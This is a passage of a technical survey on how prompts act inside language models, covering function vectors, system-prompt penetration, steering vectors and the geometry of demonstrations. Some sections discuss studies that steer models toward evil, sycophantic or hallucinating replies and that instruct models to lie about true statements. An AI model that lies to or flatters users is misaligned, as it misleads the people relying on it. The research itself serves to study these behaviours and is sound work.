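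### Telling a model the task and showing it

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended function vectors from demonstrations to instructions. To score attention heads, Todd and colleagues had hidden the task by shuffling the demonstrations' labels. An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues replaced it with tokens about as probable as the instruction, a passage of ordinary text, or an instruction for another task. They scored the heads in the same way and built the instruction's function vector from the top 20.

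They did this for 50 simple tasks, mainly in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the vector to a bare query raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Written instructions gave 83% and 85% accuracy in the two instruction-tuned models, so the vector captures much, but not all, of an instruction's effect.

The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations had 7 heads in common in both versions of the 3B model and 4 in both versions of the 8B model. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompt use different, partly overlapping mechanisms. The overlap is small but greater than chance, since two random sets of 20 heads in these models would share fewer than one on average. The top demonstration heads had average scores two to five times higher than the top instruction heads, which suggests that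 the effect of an instruction is spread over more heads. These counts may therefore underestimate the overlap, because a head could matter for both kinds of prompt and still miss one of the lists.

Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, selecting heads with one kind of prompt and taking those heads' outputs from the other. Accuracy fell both ways, but usually less when they selected heads with instructions and took the outputs from demonstrations. They infer that instructions rely on heads with a minor role in learning from demonstrations, while the main demonstration heads are less useful for instructions. The heads' causal scores support this asymmetry only in absolute terms. When scores are measured as a share of what each prompt type's own heads achieve, the asymmetry is reversed in all four models. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for example, the instruction heads reached 16% of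 the demonstration heads' score on demonstrations, while the demonstration heads reached 37% of the instruction heads' score on instructions.

Adding both vectors worked better than adding either alone in three of the four main models, which fits the common advice to give a model both an instruction and examples. However, adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so part of the gain comes from a stronger intervention rather than extra information. Doubling one vector did not compare as well when the researchers chose the best layer for each intervention, or tested a vector in the kind of prompt it did not come from. So the two vectors probably carry somewhat different information.

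Training also affects demonstration and instruction vectors differently. Davidson and colleagues compared four stages of OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers release intermediate versions. Demonstration vectors worked at every stage. Instruction vectors were weaker in the base model, and improved after training on example replies and again after training on preferences between replies. In several cases, an instruction vector from a tuned model could also steer its base version, although not in the Llama-3.2 models. Where this worked, the base model could evidently perform the task once it had the vector, but lacked a good way to produce it from an instruction.

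A common representation may still exist, since Davidson and colleagues report only that function vectors did not reveal one. Different attention heads can write the same information to the residual stream, and the outputs of the heads that both prompts shared became more alike in later layers.

### When the model forms the task

An instruction often comes before the text it applies to. The model could condense the instruction immediately, or only after it has processed the text and must produce an answer.

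Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, tested whether OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters summarize an instruction before reading the query. They saved the activation at the instruction's last token, usually a full stop, and inserted it before a query that had no instruction. The correct answer then ranked higher among the model's possible next tokens. The saved activation came from before the query and could not have contained anything about it, so the models must have formed some usable summary of the instruction before reaching the query.

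Inserting activations at two layers together often helped more than the sum of the effects of inserting at each layer alone. Bigoulaeva and colleagues take this as evidence that the layers interact non-linearly. A simpler mechanism may also contribute. The patched run lacks the instruction's other tokens, so the position that receives the first activation cannot gather anything more from them in later layers. The second insertion may supply the information that position would have gathered.

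In the 1B models, they then traced the strongest attention links from the instruction's last token to the answer. They describe the digest as a selector of later circuits because different instructions used nearly the same heads in early layers but different heads in later ones. That reading is reasonable, but this part of the work only follows attention and doesn't test whether disabling the selected heads stops the task. One instruction consisted of a question about whether an animal can fly, followed by a sentence requiring "yes" or "no". Its most influential links began at the first full stop, where the question was already complete, rather than at its last token.

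Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found a seemingly opposite result in Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and repeated the main tests on Qwen3 models. Their prompts gave demonstrations in a question-and-answer layout. After the first full example, a simple classifier could identify which of 14 tasks the prompt showed from the activation at almost any formatting token, such as a "Q" or a line break. Inserting most of these activations into a prompt without demonstrations did not make the model perform the task, but inserting the one at the colon just before the answer did so reliably.

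This task vector could also be short-lived. When a prompt called for several different tasks in a row, the vector at the colon restored only the first one, and vectors for the later tasks formed at the commas before their answers. In two counting tasks, no single vector recovered even half of the accuracy that the examples themselves gave, even with 32 examples in the source prompt. Those tasks may need information that the model spreads over several tokens or layers.

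The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. An instruction has an end, where the task is fully specified, while a list of demonstrations can always continue. The patches also tested different things, since Bigoulaeva and colleagues put their activation where the whole query could attend to it, whereas Li and colleagues mostly moved activations between matching formatting tokens at one layer. Both processes could occur in a single run, with the end of the instruction storing a summary of the task and attention heads bringing it to the last position when the model has to answer, though neither study traces this whole process.

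Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, tried to find the layer at which Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters start acting on an instruction. One prompt contained "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", followed by a request for the value of "glyph". One layer at a time, they replaced the activation at this last "glyph" with the activation from the same prompt with "fruit" in its place. In early layers, this usually changed the answer from "sigma" to "orange", but beyond a certain layer it almost never did.

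They call this layer the *onset* of the instruction, where the model shifts from reading the instruction to carrying it out. Chaining two tasks together left the onset at about the same depth. Replacing the activation at the last token of the prompt had almost no effect in layers before the onset and a moderate effect in layers after it, which suggests that the information had moved to that token.

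The experiment directly shows only that later positions have already received the information they need from the keyword by the onset. But the list comes before the keyword, so early layers could look up "sigma" at the keyword's own position. If they do, execution starts before the onset, and a patch there may transfer part of the answer along with the instruction. In a control, patches at the list tokens changed no answers, but this cannot show whether the early lookup happens. Those tokens precede the only difference between the two prompts, so their activations are identical and the patch replaces each one with itself.

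In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested which token positions need access to the instruction. They asked models from the Llama-3.1, OLMo-2 and Qwen-2.5 families to make yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points when they prevented only the sentence from attending to the instruction, and by 58 points when they prevented all later tokens from attending to it.

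The models could therefore answer fairly well even when the instruction was unavailable while they processed the sentence, as long as it was available when they produced the answer. Probing results support this, since probes' accuracy at predicting the correct judgment from the sentence's activations fell by only 0.8 points under either block. Putting the instruction after the sentence, or replacing it with four examples, also changed the sentence's activations much less than those at the answer.

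The 58-point drop took accuracy from about 66% to about 8%, far below the 50% that guessing "yes" or "no" would give. The models must mostly have stopped answering in the required form, so the drop is weak evidence about whether they could still judge the sentence. The 4-point drop is better evidence, but it may depend on the tasks, because a model probably detects bad grammar even without being asked to. An instruction to attend to something unusual, such as the third letter of every word, might have to take effect while the model is reading.

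### The same heads in a different role

Lists of important heads, like those of Davidson and colleagues, do not show what a head does under each prompt. To study this, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, kept the facts in a prompt fixed and changed only the instruction. Each prompt specified which of the links from A to B, B to C, and A to C existed. Under one instruction, the model had to determine whether a path ran from A through B to C. Under another, it had to determine whether the direct link from A to C existed.

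In five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, researchers selected three attention heads and a later point in the residual stream. They slightly changed the output of one head at a time and measured the effect later in the model. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, when the instruction changed from the path to the direct link, the first head's influence on the third more than doubled, from 0.0107 to 0.0238 on a standardised scale, and its influence on the second went from −0.0145 to almost zero. The other four models also showed changes, mostly in connections to or from the second head.

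Mohapatra and Bassett report that the pattern of influence changed more between instructions than the pattern of the heads' importance for the answer did. The difference was 12 to 30 degrees in three models and less than 1 degree in a fourth. This comparison is weak because the later point in the residual stream accounted for at least 97.8% of the squared size of the importance pattern, so that pattern could change direction only slightly.

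Their next experiment is more convincing. The researchers instructed Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B to read either the first fact or the second. They computed the average difference between early activations under the two instructions and added it to the activations for a prompt that still asked for the first fact. The same later heads then responded more to the second fact, although the instruction's wording and the weights had not changed.

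The edit also altered how one head affected another. For each prompt, Mohapatra and Bassett built one linear map from the second head's output to the third head's response before the edit, and another after it. They used these maps to predict the effect of a separate change to the facts. In Gemma, the map for the current condition had 53.6% less error than the average of the two maps. In Qwen the reduction was only 5.0%, so the changed connection explains much less there. Still, a head that matters for two prompts doesn't have to have the same function in both. This also applies to the few heads that instructions and demonstrations share.

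If components adapt to each instruction, there may be no general signal that a model is following one. *How LLMs Follow Instructions* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026) trained probes to separate replies that met an instruction from replies that did not. It used nine tasks, including word counts, JSON format and sentiment, in three tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. A probe trained on all nine tasks did worse than single-task probes did at their best, and the single-task probes transferred mainly to a few other tasks. This is only weak evidence against a strong common signal, because a probe for "write a positive review" can succeed by detecting positive text, even if the model never checks whether it has followed the instruction.

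Rocchetti and Ferrara also found almost no signal before the reply began, and concluded that models monitor compliance as they write rather than planning it in advance. But their design may guarantee the lack of an early signal. Some of the replies came from existing datasets, and if the same prompt precedes a compliant reply and a non-compliant one, the model's activations before the reply are identical, so no probe could tell them apart even if the model had planned whether to comply.

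### How much a system prompt changes

Commercial assistants usually receive a system prompt, a block of instructions that the developer places before the user's message. It might set a persona or a format, or limit what the assistant should discuss. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how far such prompts change activations in 17 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, a much wider range than in the other work on instructions.

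They combined 20 short system prompts with 100 general queries. For each query, they recorded the activations at its tokens with and without the system prompt, and compared them at every layer with a measure called *centered kernel alignment*, or CKA. Let $X$ hold the activations without the prompt, one row per token, and $Y$ those with it. After subtracting the average row from each matrix to get $\bar X$ and $\bar Y$, they computed

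$$\mathrm{CKA}(\bar X,\bar Y) = \frac{\lVert \bar Y^\top \bar X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \bar X^\top \bar X\rVert_F\,\lVert \bar Y^\top \bar Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The measure compares how the tokens are arranged relative to one another. A value of 1 means the arrangement is the same, apart from a rotation or a uniform change of scale, and lower values mean that the system prompt has rearranged it.

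Usama and Chang counted a layer as altered if its average CKA over the queries fell below 0.95. The share of altered layers is the prompt's *penetration*:

$$\mathrm{Pen}(s) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\overline{\mathrm{CKA}}^{(\ell)}(s,s_0) < 0.95\right]$$

for a system prompt $s$, the condition without one $s_0$, and a model with $L$ layers. Comparisons under identical prompts gave an average CKA of 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. The threshold is therefore about 16 standard deviations below that average, not the 300 that Usama and Chang state, but this is still far outside the noise. Changing the threshold to anything between 0.90 and 0.99 hardly altered the order of the models.

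The averages below cover the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters:

| Kind of system prompt | Example | Layers altered |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology." | 50.3% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% |
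| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

Prompt length does not explain the differences, because the safety prompts were slightly longer on average than the personas. The gap between persona and safety prompts also appeared in the largest models, at 81.5% against 9.1% in Llama-3.1-70B and 33.0% against 5.1% in Qwen-2.5-72B. Model family also matters a great deal. When Usama and Chang averaged the similarity over all the prompts, the share of altered layers ranged from 3.6% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B. The share levelled off at about 20% in the larger Qwen models but kept rising with size in the Llama family.

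In a second test, Usama and Chang subtracted the activations without a system prompt from those with one, and trained a classifier at each layer to identify the kind of prompt from the difference. Accuracy averaged 97.8% in the 14 smaller models and exceeded 85% at every layer, compared with 21% by chance. Every layer therefore contained information about the kind of prompt, including the many layers that counted as unaltered.

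Once an early attention head writes information about the system prompt at a query token, the residual stream carries it through every later layer unless one of them removes it, so a probe can read it there even if the model never uses it. The classifier's task was also fairly easy. It had 19 prompts to recognise, each paired with 100 queries, so unless whole prompts were held out of training, it could succeed by learning the individual prompts instead of the categories.

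Usama and Chang interpret the gap between the tests as a difference between encoding an instruction and restructuring computation in response to it. On this view, models register safety instructions but hardly act on them. The measurements do not establish this interpretation, for several reasons.

The instructions differed in how often they applied. A persona or a format changes the wording of nearly every reply, but a model told to refuse requests about violence should answer a question about history much as it did before. The 100 queries were general, so the safety instructions may have scored low only because they applied to few of them. One of the four prompts in the safety group removed all restrictions, yet its layer profile was almost identical to those of the restrictive prompts, with an average correlation of 0.997. Usama and Chang infer that opposite instructions use the same pathways.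 But the profiles should also be nearly identical if neither instruction was relevant to most of the queries. A fair test would use requests that the model should answer under one instruction and refuse under the other.

CKA also misses uniform shifts. Suppose that a system prompt adds the same vector $v$ to the activation at every query token, so that $y_i = x_i + v$. CKA subtracts the average row, which removes $v$, so the score is 1 no matter how large $v$ is. The classifier would easily detect this shift. A layer that scores high on both tests may therefore carry a uniform shift rather than information that the model ignores. Such shifts can affect behaviour. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, subtracted activations without an instruction from activations with it, and used the resulting vectors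 to make models comply better with constraints such as output format.

The position of the measurements is also a problem. Usama and Chang compared activations while the model read the query, before it generated anything. Waldis and colleagues found that blocking an instruction's influence on the text being judged did little harm, but that the instruction remained essential when the model answered. If safety instructions work the same way, most of their effect would appear at tokens that the CKA comparison left out.

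Usama and Chang tested whether the altered layers affect behaviour. In each model, they took the five most altered layers (those with the lowest CKA) and replaced their activations with those from a run without the system prompt. They then did the same for the five least altered layers. Replacing the most altered layers changed the output more in 16 of the 17 models. But they used only ten queries per model, all requests for Python code, and scored the outputs by the share of lines that looked like code. This is decent evidence that the altered layers matter for the form of a reply. It cannot show whether the other layers matter for caution, because neither the queries nor the score tested for it.

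Among the 17 models, those with more altered layers also tended to give more varied replies under the different system prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.76. This supports CKA as a rough guide to how strongly a model responds to system prompts in general. But because the correlation compares models with each other, it does not show that a safety prompt with low penetration has little effect within one model.

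The persona result is harder to interpret than it looks in the table, because the categories overlap. The persona with the highest penetration, a Shakespearean actor who had to reply in iambic pentameter, altered 61.2% of layers. The next highest, a Python programmer who had to write only code, altered 54.5%. Both prompts are format instructions as much as personas. The grumpy old man, a persona with no explicit format requirement, altered 47.8%, and the kindergarten teacher, who had to explain everything simply, altered 36.2%. The cardiologist, lawyer, physicist and chef are also personas in the ordinary sense, but Usama and Chang put them under "domain", where the average was only 26.2%.

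They suggest that penetration grows with the distance between the requested style and the model's usual one, which fits these numbers better than the idea that personas have a special effect. CKA measures how much the arrangement of activations changes but not which traits change, so it can't show whether the grumpy old man prompt makes a model more hostile, less formal or both. If the prompt made the model more hostile by adding the same vector to the activations at every token, CKA would not register that part of the change.

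## How far a prompt's effect can be reduced to a simple shift in activations

The simplest effect a prompt could have inside a model is to add the same vector to every activation that follows it. Researchers steer models by adding steering vectors and function vectors, and ordinary prompts might work in much the same way. If so, asking for a story's emotion instead of its topic would shift the activations for every story by the same vector.

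To state this precisely, let $h^A(s)$ be the activation at some layer and position when the model processes content $s$ under prompt $A$, and $h^B(s)$ the activation under prompt $B$. The general claim is that a single map $f$ turns one into the other for all content:

$$h^B(s) \approx f\big(h^A(s)\big)$$

The strongest version is that $f$ only adds a vector, so $f(h) = h + b$. If that were true, the few thousand numbers in $b$ would describe everything the change of prompt did at that point in the model.

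### Five kinds of map

In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) compared five kinds of map to find out how complicated $f$ has to be. Each kind includes the simpler ones as special cases.

A two-dimensional example shows how the maps differ. Suppose a model reads four stories under the prompt "What topic is this text about?", and each activation has only two numbers. The first number, $x$, depends on the topic (work or family), and the second, $y$, on the emotion (joy or sadness). The table shows where four of the maps could send the stories' activations.

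| Map | Formula | Example | Joyful, work | Sad, work | Joyful, family | Sad, family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $h$ | $(x,\ y)$ | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) |
| Shift | $h + b$ | $(x+5,\ y+2)$ | (8, 3) | (8, 1) | (2, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | $cQh + b$ | $(-2y,\ 2x)$ | (−2, 6) | (2, 6) | (−2, −6) | (2, −6) |
| Rotation with scaling by axis | $DQh + b$ | $(-6y,\ x)$ | (−6, 3) | (6, 3) | (−6, −3) | (6, −3) |
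| Affine | $Mh + b$ | $(x/3+3y,\ y)$ | (4, 1) | (−2, −1) | (2, 1) | (−4, −1) |

Here $b$ is a vector, $c$ a positive number, $Q$ a rotation or reflection, $D$ a matrix that scales each axis separately, and $M$ any matrix. The fifth kind of map is a small neural network, which can also bend the plane.

Under the original prompt, two stories on the same topic are 2 apart and two with the same emotion are 6 apart, so the stories group by topic. A shift moves all four stories together, so these distances do not change. Rotation with uniform scaling doubles every distance, which keeps the grouping the same, but it also puts the emotion in the first coordinate. This matters if a later layer uses only that coordinate. Scaling the axes separately makes the stories group by emotion, because two on the same topic are now 12 apart and two with the same emotion are still 6 apart. The affine map can mix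 the coordinates freely, and in this example it makes the first coordinate positive for both joyful stories and negative for both sad ones.

### How well the maps imitate a change of prompt

Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) and three vision-language models, which also take images (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B). They used three sets of texts and three sets of images, each with 1,000 to 1,920 items, which varied in features such as emotion, style and number. For each pair of prompts, they recorded the activation at the last input token in every layer. They fitted the maps on four fifths of the items and tested them on the rest. A map's score was the share of the change between prompts that it explained:

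$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_s \lVert h^B(s) - f(h^A(s))\rVert^2}{\sum_s \lVert h^B(s) - h^A(s)\rVert^2}$$

A shift explained the largest share of a prompt's effect, especially in early layers. Allowing any affine map added the next most, followed by rotation with uniform scaling. Separate scaling of the axes and the neural network each added little. This order was the same for all six kinds of prompt pair, including pairs that started from an irrelevant question such as "What is the capital of France?" In early layers, a shift explained less of the effect in OPT-2.7B, the oldest and smallest of the three language models, than in the other two.

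Cheng and Kriegeskorte then tested whether the maps could change a model's behavior. They patched the mapped activation into a run under prompt $A$, at the last token in one layer. They also checked whether the distances between items now matched the task in prompt $B$. The affine map was the simplest that nearly recovered the pattern of distances, and the neural network did only slightly better. Answers improved with each richer map, although a shift alone had a substantial effect.

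Researchers tried to make LLaVA-OneVision-7B answer "How many people are in this image?" when the prompt asked "Are there people in this image?" With a shift at layer 22 of 28, the model answered "two", "four" or "five" for some photos, matching its answers when the researchers inserted the real activation from the counting prompt. But it still answered "no" for photos without people, where the affine map produced "0" or "zero". When the original question was about the capital of France, the shift changed "Paris" to "two", whatever the photo showed, while the affine map produced answers that varied with the photo and mostly agreed with those from the real activation. The activation behind "Paris" must therefore have held some information about the people in the photo, in a form that later layers weren't using.

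A map that explains most of the change in activations may explain much less of the change in behaviour. The average difference between two prompts includes things like the form of the answer, which a shift captures well. Differences between individual photos make up less of the total change in activations, but the right answer depends on them.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte suggest that the affine map does better because it mixes dimensions, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Any matrix $M$ is equivalent to a rotation, a scaling along each axis and a second rotation, and the second rotation doesn't affect distances. With the right rotation, rotating and then scaling each axis could therefore produce every pattern of distances that an affine map can. It did worse than the affine map because the researchers reused the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations before the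 axes were scaled separately. Their result does show that a prompt stretches some directions more than others.

An affine map has a simple form but many parameters. Each activation in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, so a shift has 4,096 parameters and an affine map has almost 17 million. Outside the earliest layers, maps for Llama-3-8B hardly depended on the wording of the target prompt, but they did depend on the content of the text used to fit them. When the researchers fitted maps on emotional stories and applied them to passages in different writing styles, the share explained by the shift fell markedly in deeper layers. Maps transferred better in the other direction.

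The study covers only instructions, not demonstrations or learned prompts, and it changes activations at a single layer and token position. That position comes after the content, where the model is already preparing its answer. In late layers, the maps may partly be turning one answer into another, a problem Heimersheim and Nanda raise about late patches in general.

### Vectors that imitate a prompt

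Rather than comparing two prompts at one position, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, followed one prompt's effect through a whole reply. They had a model write a reply under a steering prompt and then fed the same reply back without that prompt. The difference at reply token $i$ is the vector that the prompt effectively added there:

$$\Delta_i = h_i^{\text{prompted}} - h_i^{\text{unprompted}}$$

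If a prompt simply shifted activations by a fixed amount, its effect $\Delta_i$ would be the same at every token. When Llama-3.2-3B was prompted to be sycophantic, $\Delta_i$ was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. The effect was also uneven for other traits and models.

Heyman and Vandeputte therefore designed a steering method that keeps one direction $z$ but varies its strength with the activation:

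$$\tilde h_i = h_i + \alpha\,\max(0,\ w^\top h_i + c)\,z$$

They trained $w$, $c$ and $z$ to reproduce the activations of successful prompted replies and compared the result with fixed vectors. The scores below, from 0 to 100, show how strongly replies expressed a trait (evil, sycophancy or hallucination) when they were as coherent as the prompted replies.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
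|---|---|---|---|
| Average-difference vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Fixed vector trained to imitate, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Fixed vectors trained to imitate, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Varying strength, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the strength helped a lot when the method acted in a single layer but made little difference when it acted in every layer. A set of fixed vectors can therefore do about as well as a prompt for these traits, even though the prompt itself doesn't act as a fixed vector. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the model redistributes the fixed additions to the right tokens in later layers. The varying-strength method also produced activations close to those produced by the prompt. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, its activations from layer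 10 onwards were closer to the prompted ones than were those from a second prompt that asked for the same trait in other words.

The imitation worked less well for instructions about format. Gemma-2-9B followed them 85.7% of the time with a prompt and 71.9% of the time with the best imitation. For several kinds of instruction, training barely reduced the difference from the prompted activations, so a single direction was probably not enough. Some instructions also included details, such as the number of sections to write, that one vector for the whole category could not supply.

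*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the usual test for comparing prompting with methods that edit activations. In each task, a model must work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into replies to unrelated requests. Another language model gives each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for use of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply that mentions the bridge but ignores the request scores zero. In Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, prompting scored higher than every method that edited activations.

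Later methods have closed much of that gap. On the layer-20 tasks, prompting scored 0.731 in the smaller model and 1.075 in the larger one, while an average-difference vector scored only 0.178 and 0.322. Heyman and Vandeputte's best imitation of prompting reached 0.871 and 1.120, but it acted in every layer, and the smaller model's replies became noticeably less relevant. A single fixed vector trained with a better method scored 0.606 and 0.892 in earlier work they quote, still below the prompt.

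*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) also found that prompting scored higher on this test. Its method removes from a steering vector whatever the concept shares with other concepts, such as a common topic. The resulting vector scored 0.78 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.84 in Gemma-2-9B, against 0.97 and 1.03 for a prompt. The vector scored higher than the prompt on other tests. In Gemma-2-9B, it scored 89.4 out of 100 for expressing an emotion, compared with 76.7 for the prompt. On a test of truthful and informative answers, it scored 92.2, while the prompt scored 71.9, below the unsteered model's 79.5.

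The vectors outperformed prompts partly because Xenos and colleagues tuned the vector's settings for each concept but gave the prompt only a short instruction. Results also depend on where a vector comes from. In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), vectors from the last token of a prompt steered successfully 47.6% of the time on average, compared with 19.8 to 42.6% for vectors from other sources. Even a vector that outperforms a prompt may work differently from the prompt.

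### What demonstrations change

Demonstrations fit the idea of a single shift less well than instructions do. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) studied base models that sorted sentences into five categories, such as joy, sadness, fear, anger and surprise. For a model to answer correctly, its activations for the five categories must lie far enough apart, and the final conversion to words must match each group with the right label. The researchers measured the separation with *manifold capacity*, roughly the number of categories that a linear readout can tell apart per dimension.

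Demonstrations increased the separation between categories in early and middle layers, at the tokens of the sentence itself. An instruction barely increased it there and acted mainly at the last token. Soft prompts, which are input vectors learned by training, acted mostly in late layers but gave higher accuracy than demonstrations. Prompts with broadly similar results thus changed the models in different places. Demonstrations increased the separation partly by reducing the number of dimensions over which each category spread. Adding the same vector to every sentence's activations couldn't have caused this reduction, because it leaves each category's spread unchanged.

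The quality of the readout varied independently of the separation in the final layer. With five demonstrations, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on which examples the prompt contained, but the separation barely changed. A shift might repair some of these failures, since adding a vector before the readout raises the scores of some labels relative to others.

Kirsanov and colleagues compared demonstrations with the bare sentence, so their prompts differed in length as well as content. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) separated the effects of length and content by replacing the demonstrations with random text of the same length. Ovcharov tested 12 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and measured the shift in the activation at the answer position as one minus its cosine similarity to the activation without demonstrations.

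In Llama 3.3 70B, the demonstrations moved the activation by a cosine distance of 0.319, and random text moved it by 0.252, or 79% as much. This was the only model in which demonstrations lowered accuracy on both tasks, classifying news and predicting the outcome of court cases. The apparent distortion by misleading examples was therefore mostly an effect of a longer prompt. The paper's abstract gives the share due to length as 40 to 79%, but its figures for individual models range from 11 to 79%, with a median of about 22%. Length accounted for more than half in only two models. These shares are approximate, because cosine distances aren't additive and random text may move the activation in a different direction from real examples.

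After subtracting the effect of length, Ovcharov found that models whose activations moved more tended to gain more from demonstrations on the news task. The rank correlation was 0.65 across ten models and fell to 0.50 without the most extreme model. Preventing the last token in Llama 3.3 70B from attending to the demonstrations raised accuracy from 55.9% to 59.3%, a difference of seven answers out of 204. This is weak evidence that the demonstrations themselves did harm.

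Prompt length is unlikely to explain all of Kirsanov and colleagues' result either. In another experiment, demonstrations of a different task also increased the separation between the categories, but demonstrations of the matching task increased it more, even though both kinds of prompt should be about equally long.

A closer look at attention shows why demonstrations do more than add something. The weights in an attention head sum to one, so any attention that goes to the demonstrations is no longer available for the rest of the prompt. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, write a head's output $u$ as

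$$u = w\,u' + b, \qquad b = \sum_{i \in \text{demonstrations}} \alpha_i v_i$$

where $u'$ is what the output would be if the head ignored the demonstrations, $w$ is the share of attention left for other tokens, and $\alpha_i$ and $v_i$ are the attention weight and value of demonstration token $i$. If a head gives 80% of its attention to the demonstrations, then $w$ is 0.2. The head shrinks everything it collects from other tokens to a fifth and adds $b$.

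This equation is exact, and would hold equally for an instruction or for random text. But $w$ and $b$ can change with every query, so it doesn't yet give a fixed map. Xiong and colleagues averaged them over example queries for every head and then applied the averages, which they call a *task operator*, to queries without demonstrations. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The results for Qwen3-8B are typical, with accuracy in percent:

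| Task | Eight demonstrations | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalising | 100.0 | 94.5 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Translation | 68.8 | 49.2 | 36.7 | 67.2 |
| Removing duplicates | 76.6 | 9.4 | 57.0 | 65.6 |
| Reversing a sequence | 67.2 | 9.4 | 21.1 | 60.2 |

Without demonstrations or any intervention, the model scored zero on all four tasks. A fixed vector was enough for capitalising but not for reversing a sequence. Where the change is applied explains much of this. In Qwen3-4B, the operator's accuracy on reversing fell from 39.1% to 7.8% when it acted only on the fixed wording around the query, and no longer on the query's content or the output.

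Xiong and colleagues also tested the scaling and the addition separately at the fixed wording, and each scored 0% on translation and capitalising. They conclude that addition is insufficient, but this can't be true in general, because a function vector only adds and it reached 94.5% on capitalising in the same model. More likely, their additions, which are spread over every layer, disrupt the model when the matching reductions are missing.

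### When a prompt reverses a direction

Telling a model to lie is a good test of the shift idea, because the right response to the instruction depends on the content. The model has to call true statements false and false statements true. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, gave models true and false statements under honest and lying prompts. In each condition, they took the average activation for true statements, $\mu_T$, minus the average for false ones, $\mu_F$. If the lying prompt added one vector $v$ to every activation, this difference would stay the same:

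$$(\mu_T + v) - (\mu_F + v) = \mu_T - \mu_F$$

In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the differences under the two prompts pointed the same way. From about layer 9 they diverged, becoming perpendicular and then, in late layers, nearly opposite. The pattern held across 156 varied wordings of the instruction to lie. It also appeared when the researchers told the model to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and when the model had to say whether an object was on the left or the right from another person's viewpoint.

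A shift in late layers can't produce this reversal, though an affine map could. Yang and colleagues describe it as a rotation of the model's representation of truth. The measurements also fit a plainer account in which nothing rotates. Suppose that activations contain one direction $t$ for whether the statement is true and another, $a$, for whether the model is about to answer "True". In an honest run, the two agree and the difference between averages is $t + a$. In a lying run, they conflict and the difference is $t - a$. If $t$ and $a$ are perpendicular, the cosine between the two differences is

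$$\frac{\lVert t\rVert^2 - \lVert a\rVert^2}{\lVert t\rVert^2 + \lVert a\rVert^2}$$

This value starts at 1 when the model has not yet formed an answer, passes through 0 when both parts are equally strong, and approaches −1 as the answer becomes dominant. The researchers kept only trials in which the model followed the instruction, so the answer in the lying condition was always the opposite of the truth. Their measure therefore can't show which of the two accounts is correct.

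Yang and colleagues also looked for the attention heads responsible. They replaced the outputs of individual heads in honest runs with average outputs from lying runs. Replacing a handful of heads in the middle layers reproduced most of the change in the model's answers and also widened the angle between the directions. Replacing the same number of random heads did almost nothing. If the averages covered both true and false statements, the replacement outputs were the same for every statement and carried no information about which ones were true. In that case, the instruction to lie may reach the middle layers as a fixed signal, much like a steering vector, which later layers combine with information about whether each statement is true.

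## Theories of why prompting works, and limits on what a prompt can do

Experiments on attention heads and activations show what a prompt changes, but they don't explain why a network trained only to predict text responds usefully to prompts. One theory is that the model uses the prompt as evidence about which task the text belongs to. Another is that a model reading demonstrations does the equivalent of a training step on them. A more recent proposal is that any context acts like a temporary change to the weights. Separately, mathematicians have tried to prove which behaviours a prompt could produce in principle.

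### The prompt as evidence about a hidden task

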